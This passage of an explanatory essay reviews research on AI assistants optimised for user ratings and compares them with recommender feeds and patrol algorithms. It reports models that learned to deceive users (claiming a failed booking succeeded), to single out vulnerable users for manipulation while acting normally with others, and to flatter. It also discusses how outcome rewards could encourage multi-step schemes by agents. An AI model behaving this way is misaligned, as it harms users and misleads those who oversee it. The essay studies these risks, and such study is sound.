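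Users noticed the flattery within days, so the harm wasn't slow. An assistant that leaned only slightly toward agreement could have passed the same tests without drawing public complaints, and its effects would have had much longer to build up.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users who wanted, for example, emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned harmful ways of getting good ratings, including telling users that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, a model learned to recognize and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

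An evaluation based on average users would therefore miss most of the harm. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad replies, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many real users respond that way.

Evidence from real people suggests that ratings do favor flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less agreeable model. They also rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who optimized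 for those ratings would make the problem worse.

Users may rate an assistant's help differently after they have acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations positively more often when the potential for such harm was greater. Ratings tended to fall below normal when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's judgment instead of their own. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations well, so waiting for a later rating would correct only some mistakes. These are correlations in one company's data, and a single conversation rarely shows what a user did next.

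*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend, so the result may reflect lonely people talking to chatbots more. Four weeks is also a short time for someone's social life to change.

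### Where the comparison with feeds and patrols holds

Developers of both assistants and feeds measure users' immediate reactions. A myopic assistant, like a myopic recommender, can change its users without any incentive to do so. If critical users leave and those who enjoy agreement stay, the next round of ratings will favor agreement more strongly, even if nobody's preferences change.

The patrol loop is a weaker match for AI assistants. A police force can't discover crimes in a district where it never sends officers, whereas a developer can generate ten replies to the same question, including ones the current assistant would never give, and ask raters to compare them. This largely solves the problem of missing data for immediate quality, but not for slow effects, because raters can't observe how a year with a different assistant would have changed someone.

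The biggest difference is that people can tell an assistant about long-run effects. A patrol algorithm has no input for a warning that its records reflect where officers went last year. A language model can take into account an instruction to help students practice instead of giving them answers, and it can use what researchers have learned about dependence. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by changing the model's standing instructions, which it said quickly reduced much of the damage while it restored the old version.

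An instruction isn't enough if training rewards the assistant for ignoring it. Suppose an AI tutor's instructions discourage giving away answers, but students give higher ratings to replies that contain them. Each round of training on those ratings will weaken the instruction's effect. An agent that can predict which replies make people dependent could also use that prediction either to avoid those replies or to choose them. Farquhar and colleagues note that short-sighted training doesn't prevent long-range behavior, just as training a model to predict the next word doesn't prevent it from writing a coherent paragraph.

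Showing a single post in a feed rarely matters, but an agent with access to a bank account or a company's servers can cause serious damage with one command. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step well below the size at which it could be unacceptably dangerous by itself. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for very capable agents.

Agents also may not keep the short horizon of feeds. A feed can earn money one click at a time, but a company that uses an agent for a three-month project cares about the finished work. If developers reward the agent for the final result, they bring back the incentive for multi-step schemes. They could instead reward each step by approval, but then they need an overseer who understands the project well enough to judge it halfway through.
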